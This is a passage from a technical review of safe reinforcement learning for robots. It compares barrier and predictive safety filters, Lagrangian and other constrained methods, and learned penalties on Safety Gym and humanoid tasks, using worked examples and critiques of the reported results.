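In the walking task, FAITH kept 97% of the unfiltered return. The barrier filter with α = 1 also kept 97%, but it had about 12 unsafe episodes out of 4,096, compared with 2 for FAITH. After a push, the best barrier setting, α = 0, was safe in 84.52% of episodes, less than one percentage point below FAITH.

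Zhang and colleagues left the penalty methods out of the humanoid test because those methods performed poorly. They published no figures for them, so the size of FAITH's advantage over a penalty on this robot is unknown. FAITH's task reward still contained safety terms that penalised contact forces on the robot, most heavily on the head and hands, so only the protection of the person had moved from the reward to the filter.

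### What filters need and where they fail

A barrier filter can allow unsafe actions if its model of the robot is wrong. If the filter assumes the corridor robot can change speed instantly and uses the distance d to the wall as its barrier, its condition on the speed v is v ≤ αd. With α at 3 per second, the robot may drive at 2 metres per second until it is 0.67 metres from the wall, although it needs 1 metre to stop. In the FAITH braking problem, PPO trained with a filter that had this flaw was never safe at an α of 3. At an α of 0.5, it was safe in 99.95% of episodes but had a noticeably lower return. With an exact barrier function, it was always safe and its return was close to the best possible.

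Predictive filters need a limit on the model's error. For the real Crazyflie drone, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured a maximum error of 0.127. They set the limit at 0.052, three standard deviations above the average, because the largest errors were outliers. The smaller limit leaves the drone more room to fly, but the filter does not cover the worst errors they measured.

A learned safety function needs no hand-written model, but its errors carry over to the filter. FAITH also has to keep unsafe and nearly unsafe steps from training to learn which situations are dangerous. Zhang and colleagues state that their trained filter has no formal guarantee.

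No filter can make a doomed state safe. When the corridor robot is 0.6 metres from the wall at full speed, the barrier condition from the start of this section requires braking at 4 metres per second squared, twice what the brakes can deliver, so a filter that searches for the nearest safe action finds none. FAITH's formula still applies, because with a large λ it favours the action with the lowest predicted harm. From the 350 doomed starts sampled in the braking problem, FAITH matched the lowest possible average harm, but so did PPO with a penalty weight of 100.

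On the pushed humanoid, Zhang and colleagues looked separately at the episodes in which every controller failed. FAITH's robot entered the protected zone by 15.3 centimetres on average, compared with 16.5 for the best barrier filter and 25.3 without a filter. After a hard push, it often fell away from the person instead of keeping its balance, which explains its low return. The real G1 did the same in demonstrations with boxes in place of a person, but there were too few trials to estimate a failure rate. These tests did not count a fall as a violation, though it would be one for a robot that must also stay upright.

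## Penalties set by the learner during training

In most of the methods described so far, the designer sets the weight of a safety penalty before training and finds out afterwards how safe the robot is. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead sets a limit on unsafe behaviour, such as 25 unsafe steps per episode, and the training algorithm searches for a penalty weight that keeps the robot within that limit.

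At every step the robot receives a task reward r and a separate cost c, usually 1 in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. If $J_r$ is the expected return, $J_c$ the expected total cost of an episode and d the limit, the problem is

$$\max J_r \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c \le d$$

### The multiplier as a penalty weight

The most common solution is the *Lagrangian method*. It trains the policy on the reward r − λc, then adjusts the weight λ, known as the Lagrange multiplier:

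$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\big)$$

The step size η controls how fast the multiplier λ changes. The multiplier rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls while the cost is below it. Between updates λ is constant, so the policy trains on a fixed penalty. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position* that fixed penalties are the special case where η is zero.

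The wheeled robot from the first section can illustrate three updates. Its straight route spends 5 steps in the hazard, its detour avoids the hazard, and the detour is better once the penalty exceeds about 0.21 per step. Suppose the limit is 2 unsafe steps per episode, η is 0.04, and the robot always learns the best route for the current λ.

| Update | λ | Best route | Unsafe steps | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
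| 1 | 0 | Straight | 5 | 0 + 0.04 × 3 = 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.12 | Straight | 5 | 0.12 + 0.04 × 3 = 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.24 | Detour | 0 | 0.24 − 0.04 × 2 = 0.16 |

When λ is 0.16, the straight route is best again, so λ never settles. It repeats a cycle of five updates, two with the straight route and three with the detour. The average cost is exactly 2, although no single episode has a cost of 2.

In real training the policy changes gradually between updates, but the multiplier λ can still oscillate. A common remedy, borrowed from control engineering, is to make λ respond to the trend in the cost as well as its current level, which damps the oscillation.

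The multiplier also adapts to the scale of the task reward. If the designer doubled all the task rewards in this example, the penalty needed to make the robot take the detour would rise from 0.21 to 0.42. A fixed penalty of 0.3 would no longer be enough, but λ would rise further.

### Safety Gym and the 2019 benchmark

Ray, Achiam and Amodei built Safety Gym in 2019 largely to compare methods of this kind. Its robots are the car described earlier, a simpler robot called Point that turns and drives, and a four-legged robot called Doggo. Each robot has to reach a goal, press the correct button or push a box to a target. The floor has hazard patches and, depending on the task, fragile vases, fixed pillars or moving objects. Higher difficulty levels add more of these.

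The benchmark compared PPO and TRPO trained on the task reward alone, Lagrangian versions of both with a cost limit of 25, and CPO (constrained policy optimization), which had the same limit but no penalty in its reward. At each update, CPO searches for the policy with the highest predicted return among those close to the current policy and with a predicted cost within the limit. If there is no such policy, it takes the step that reduces the cost most, regardless of the reward.

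The unconstrained agents earned high returns, but their costs were far above the limit. The Lagrangian agents reduced the cost to roughly the limit but gave up much of the return. CPO kept more of the return but, despite being more elaborate, exceeded the limit by more than the Lagrangian agents did. Ray and colleagues attributed this larger excess to errors in CPO's approximations.

*Safety Modulation* repeated part of this comparison in 2025, on six of the original Safety Gym tasks with three runs each. PPO and CPO exceeded the limit of 25 by a wide margin on all six, and Lagrangian PPO stayed close to it. The paper's own method multiplies the task reward by a weight instead of subtracting a penalty:

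$$f = \frac{3^{d}}{3^{d}-1}\left(1 - 3^{\,C-d}\right)$$

C is the cost so far in the episode plus a critic's estimate of the cost still to come. With the limit d set at 25, the weight is 0.996 when C is 20, 0.67 at 24, zero at 25 and −242 at 30. The robot therefore keeps almost all of its reward until the predicted cost is close to the limit, where the weight starts to fall steeply.

The formula assumes that the task reward is positive. A progress reward is negative when the robot moves away from its goal, and multiplying it by a negative weight makes it positive. A robot that is over the limit can therefore gain a large reward by moving away from the goal.

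In the published training curves, this method had higher returns than Lagrangian PPO on all six tasks at a similar cost. However, the two methods differed in their cost limits as well as their reward formulas. This method started with a limit of 50 and lowered it to 25 over the first 50 rounds of training, while Lagrangian PPO had a limit of 25 from the start. Without that schedule, the method's return on the harder Point goal task was much lower, so the looser early limit may explain part of its lead.

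### When the limit is zero

A limit of 25 makes sense for wear on a motor, but not for collisions with people. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) tested eleven methods with a limit of zero on Safety Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Safety Gym.

When the limit on safety cost is zero, a Lagrange multiplier can never fall, because the cost is never negative. The hazard robot's λ would rise from 0 to 0.2 to 0.4 and stop there, since the detour has no safety cost. A real robot still has occasional accidents, and each one permanently raises the multiplier. Wagner and colleagues argue that the result then depends heavily on the multiplier's starting value. A low starting value can leave the robot unsafe, while a high one can make it permanently overcautious.

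CPO has a different problem when the cost limit is zero. Suppose a robot can take a shortcut through a narrow passage where driving slowly is safe but driving fast is not. An untrained robot sometimes drives fast there. The quickest way to reduce the cost is often to enter the passage less, so CPO steers the robot away from it, and the robot may never learn to drive through slowly. Wagner and colleagues prove that this happens in a small example with the same structure.

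Their method, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only a fraction β of the largest possible cost reduction and uses the remaining freedom to improve the return. It calculates one step that would raise the return most and another that would lower the cost most, then mixes them. Suppose the return step would raise the cost by 2 and the cost step would lower it by 4. With β at 0.75, the update must lower the cost by 3, so the share μ of the cost step must satisfy

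$$2(1-\mu) - 4\mu = -3 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mu = \tfrac{5}{6}$$

The mix acts as a penalty weight that the algorithm recalculates at every update. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, it can fall again when safety is easy to improve. Setting β to 1 gives a version of CPO.

The table shows results for two of the seven tasks. In the circle task, the car earns reward for driving in a circle while staying within boundaries.

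| Method | Point goal: return | Point goal: cost | Point goal: episodes without violation | Car circle: return | Car circle: cost | Car circle: episodes without violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% | 7.5 | 0.28 | 99% |
| Lagrangian PPO | 2.8 | 42 | 47% | 8.7 | 22 | 86% |
| Lagrangian TRPO | 0.11 | 17 | 79% | 13 | 18 | 81% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% | 0.96 | 0.98 | 99% |

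Each figure is an average over five runs of 20 million steps. On the circle task, SB-TRPO was as safe as CPO and earned almost eight times the return. On the goal task, every method gave up some safety or some return. CPO had the most episodes without a violation, but its negative return means it tended to end up farther from its goals. Lagrangian PPO and Lagrangian TRPO used the same limit and the same kind of penalty, yet one was much less safe and the other barely moved toward its goals.

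SB-TRPO still had a violation in about a third of its episodes on the goal task, despite the limit of zero. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards when the robot is in use. They also reran the baselines with a limit of 15, which made them considerably less safe on the easier tasks without raising their return much.

All the methods had the same task reward and the same cost signal, so these differences come from how each algorithm used the cost.

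### A penalty calculated from the size of the task

Nangue Tasse and colleagues take the opposite approach. They keep a single reward and calculate how large its penalty must be. Their *Minmax penalty* replaces the reward for entering an unsafe state, and it applies to tasks where every episode ends in either a goal or an unsafe state, without discounting:

$$\bar R = \min\left\{ R_{\min},\; (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C} \right\}$$

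$R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest task rewards. The *diameter* D is the longest average episode length over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. The *controllability* C measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of different policies, the chance of ending safely differs most from some starting state, and C is the smallest of these maximum differences across all pairs. It is 1 when actions have certain results and approaches 0 as the results become more random.

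If rewards lie between −0.1 and 1 and D is 50 steps, the penalty is −55 for a fully controllable robot (C = 1). If C is 0.1, the penalty is −550, because the robot's choices then have less effect on its risk.

D and C are almost impossible to measure on a real robot, so the algorithm estimates the penalty during training. $D R_{\min}$ is roughly the worst return the robot could get and $D R_{\max}$ the best. The algorithm therefore tracks the lowest and highest values its critic has predicted, $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$, and uses

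$$\bar R = \min\{R_{\min},\; V_{\min} - V_{\max}\}$$

This leaves out C, but the estimate can grow to compensate. Suppose the critic's predictions range from −3 to 12, so the penalty is −15. Once the critic learns that a state just before a collision is worth about −15, $V_{\min}$ falls to −15 and the penalty becomes −27, then −39 after the next round. The penalty grows as long as the robot keeps failing and never shrinks, much like a Lagrange multiplier with a limit of zero. One badly wrong prediction by the critic also enlarges it permanently.

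In a small grid world with a patch of lava, the learned penalty was larger when the agent slipped more often, as the theory predicts. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also tested fixed penalties between 0 and −5 in the same grid world. Small penalties left the agent unsafe and large ones slowed learning, while the learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well.

Their main test was PointGoal1-Hard, a Safety Gym goal task in which any collision with a hazard ends the episode with a reward of −1. They compared TRPO with the learned penalty against plain TRPO, Lagrangian TRPO and CPO. They ran each method ten times and set the cost limit to zero for Lagrangian TRPO and CPO. The three baselines earned high returns but kept colliding in a large share of episodes. TRPO with the learned penalty had a much lower failure rate but also a lower return. They report these results only as curves.

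Plain TRPO already had a safety-embedded reward in this test, since it lost 1 for each collision. The experiment therefore compares a small fixed penalty with a larger one that the algorithm learned. The larger penalty probably explains much of the improvement over plain TRPO. But the main test did not include a large fixed penalty, so it cannot show whether learning the penalty worked better than setting it to −20 or −50 by hand.

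### Testing the claim that a smaller penalty always fails

According to the theory behind the Minmax penalty, a penalty harsher than $\bar R$ makes every optimal policy as safe as possible, and any milder penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe, whatever the task rewards are. The second claim would make $\bar R$ the exact threshold.

It does hold in one of their examples. The robot receives a reward of −1 for each step, the hazard is one step away and the goal is two steps away. When actions have deterministic outcomes, D is 2 and C is 1, so $\bar R$ is −2. Walking to the goal also returns −2, so the robot does better by entering the hazard whenever the penalty is milder than −2.

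Now swap the distances. The goal is one step to the left. To the right is a one-way ramp that leads to the hazard in two steps, with no other choices along it. D is still 2 and C is still 1, so $\bar R$ is again −2. But suppose the robot receives only −1 for entering the hazard:

$$\text{goal: } -1 \qquad\qquad \text{hazard: } -1 + (-1) = -2$$

The best policy goes to the goal even though the penalty is milder than $\bar R$, so the second claim is false as stated. The example does not affect the first claim, so the Minmax penalty may still be large enough to ensure safety. It can be larger than necessary, like the threshold of Massiani and colleagues.

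### A budget the robot can see

The Lagrangian method limits the average cost, so a robot can meet a limit of 25 with no unsafe steps in half its episodes and 50 in the rest. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, set out to hold every episode to the limit. They treat the limit as a budget and add the remaining amount z to the robot's state. It starts at d and falls by the cost of each step. The reward then depends on whether any of it is left:

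$$r^{\text{Sauté}}_t = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } z_t \ge 0 \\ -n & \text{if } z_t < 0 \end{cases}$$

Because the policy takes z as an input, it can behave differently as the budget runs out. With 10 unsafe steps left, the wheeled robot could take the straight route across the hazard, which uses 5. With 2 left, it would take the detour. A policy without this input would have to treat both situations the same way.

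Sootla and colleagues prove that if n is infinite and a policy with finite losses exists, the optimal policy stays within the budget with probability one. In practice n has to be finite, but as it grows, the best achievable values converge to those of the infinite case. On a simulated double pendulum with n at 200, Lagrangian TRPO and CPO met the limit on average, but some episodes went far over it. TRPO with the Sauté reward stayed within the limit and performed best overall.

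They also tested the two changes separately on the double pendulum. The robot behaved like plain TRPO when the budget was added to its state but the task reward stayed the same. When it was trained on the new reward without seeing the budget, it became overcautious, used only part of the budget and earned much less reward. The new reward therefore made the robot safe, and adding the budget to the state recovered much of the performance.

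The size of n mattered less than the size of many earlier penalties. Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over the limit. Values of 10,000 and 100,000 led to a few more such episodes, probably because task rewards between 0 and 1 are hard to learn alongside such large numbers.

On Safety Gym, most Sauté episodes stayed within the limit, but a few exceeded it. Lagrangian TRPO and CPO earned more reward on average but regularly exceeded the limit. The comparison was unfavourable to those two methods, however, because Sootla and colleagues set the limit at the average cost of plain TRPO, so a constraint on the average required hardly any change in behaviour. Sauté does nothing to prevent violations during training.

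### The criticism that all breaches count the same

Once a Sauté robot has used up its budget, it loses n at every step until the episode ends, whatever it does. Two robots that exceed a budget of 25 at step 500 have the same return from then on, even if one finishes with a cost of 26 and the other with 200. The reward encourages a robot to delay its first breach, but adds no penalty for further hazards after it.

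Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) make this criticism in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, partly following earlier work. They add that the robot may learn little from violations, since all of them look equally bad, as collisions do under a fixed penalty.

Their alternative, UCP, is a Lagrangian version of SAC that also shows the robot its accumulated cost. It constrains the average amount by which episodes exceed the budget:

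$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; \text{episode cost} - b)\big] \le 0$$

Suppose the budget b is 25 and two episodes have costs of 0 and 50. They meet an ordinary limit because their average cost is 25, but they fail this one because they exceed the budget by an average of 12.5. A cost of 200 counts for far more than a cost of 26 because it exceeds the budget by 175 rather than 1.

The researchers tested both kinds of constraint with the car in Safety Gymnasium's easier goal task. They trained some policies with a fixed budget of 25. They trained others with budgets drawn at random from 0 to 30, so that an engineer can change the budget later without retraining.

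| Constraint | Budget in training | Return | Average cost | Episodes over budget | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 25 | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Average excess | 25 | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Average cost | Varied | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Average excess | Varied | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |

All four policies met the benchmark's limit of 25 on average, but two exceeded it in about a third of their episodes. With varied budgets, constraining the excess reduced that share from 36.4% to 9.4% and lowered the return by 2%. With a fixed budget, it reduced the share to almost zero but lowered the return by 18%. The two policies in each pair differed only in this constraint, so it very probably caused these changes.

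Moghimi and Ávila Pires also report that UCP earned far more reward than every baseline, including Sauté versions of standard algorithms, on all 16 navigation tasks. That result is weaker evidence about the shape of the penalty, because UCP's critic networks predict the whole range of possible outcomes instead of an average, which can improve learning regardless of safety.

### A limit that did not bind

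A constrained method can differ from its baseline even when the constraint has almost no effect on training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Objects Manipulation in Safety-Critical Coordinated Tasks*, Khan, Feng and colleagues trained a simulated Franka Panda arm to pick up objects near an obstacle. Each step in contact with the obstacle had a cost of 1. They report an average cost of 13.11 for PPO and 10.96 for Lagrangian PPO, a reduction of 16%.

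The cost limit was 25, however, which both policies met comfortably. The multiplier started at 1 with a step size of 0.05. Under the plain update rule, a cost of about 13 would lower it by 0.6 per update:

$$1 \;\to\; 0.4 \;\to\; 0$$

After two updates, the constrained policy would train on the task reward alone, like PPO. The small difference in cost could come from the brief initial penalty or from chance, and Khan and colleagues do not report how much the results varied between training runs. A limit of 5 would have tested the constraint.

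### The case for constraints

Ramirez and colleagues argue that fixed penalties are the wrong default whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. They write about deep learning in general, but their reasons apply to robots too.

One reason is that the right penalty may not exist. An example is minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below 0.5, where the answer is x = 0.52. A fixed penalty c turns this into minimising cos x + c sin x. For c below 1 the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit, and for c above 1 it is at 0, which is needlessly strict. At exactly 1 these two points are equally good, so no value of c gives 0.52. The robot that was permitted a small risk of failure had the same problem.

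A plain Lagrange multiplier also fails on this example, because it keeps jumping between the two extremes, as the hazard robot's multiplier did. Ramirez and colleagues reached the right answer only with the damped version, so their example supports well-designed constrained methods rather than the basic update rule.

They also argue that penalties take a lot of computation to tune, since testing each weight requires a full training run. In one experiment, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one of its two classes. They tried the same 20 values, spread over six orders of magnitude, first as penalty weights and then as step sizes for the multiplier. None of the penalty weights brought the average to within one percentage point of 70%, while 15 of the step sizes did. The constrained classifier was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the penalised one that came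 closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight, but it would have taken more runs.

Evidence from robots is more mixed. In the experiment by Marchesini and colleagues, the robot whose penalty was adjusted during training reached far fewer goals than the one with a fixed penalty, and its collision cost per goal was higher.

Their last argument is that limits make designers more accountable because others can check them. Changing a limit from 5 to 10 visibly relaxes the requirement, whereas lowering a penalty weight from 3 to 2 looks like tuning the algorithm. This is a good argument, and the car rewards examined by Knox and colleagues illustrate it, since the crash rates they allowed became clear only through a separate calculation.

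In practice, however, researchers also tune limits. Nangue Tasse and colleagues gave their baselines a limit of zero because it worked best. Moghimi and Ávila Pires chose the best of four budgets for each task after training. The benchmark's limit of 25 does not come from any safety requirement. A limit makes a designer accountable only if someone decides in advance what level of harm is acceptable.

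### The reply that one reward is enough

Nangue Tasse and colleagues argue that if a robot behaves unsafely, the designer should improve the reward rather than add a separate cost. They start from the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. A cost function can be as hard to design as a reward, and a constrained method also needs a limit and a new training objective. Their approach works with any standard algorithm that estimates values.

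The Lagrangian method is also a way of choosing a safety-embedded reward, because for any given λ it trains on the single reward r − λc. When the cost limit is zero, both the multiplier and the learned Minmax penalty grow until the robot stops failing. Under the threshold theorem's conditions, one large enough penalty makes every optimal policy safe, which is another reason to use a single reward in this case.

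The case for a single reward is weaker when the designer allows some unsafe behavior or when harms differ in severity. The Minmax penalty applies only to unsafe states that end the episode, and it penalizes them all equally. Nangue Tasse and colleagues suggest scaling it for lesser harms, but they have not tested this.

Constraints handle such cases more naturally, because each kind of harm can have its own limit. In the harder version of the car's goal task, Moghimi and Ávila Pires set separate limits for entering hazards, touching vases and knocking vases into motion. With a limit of 15 for each, the car earned a return of 14.15 at a total cost of 12.45. With a single limit for all three combined, it earned 12.5 at a cost of 17.2.
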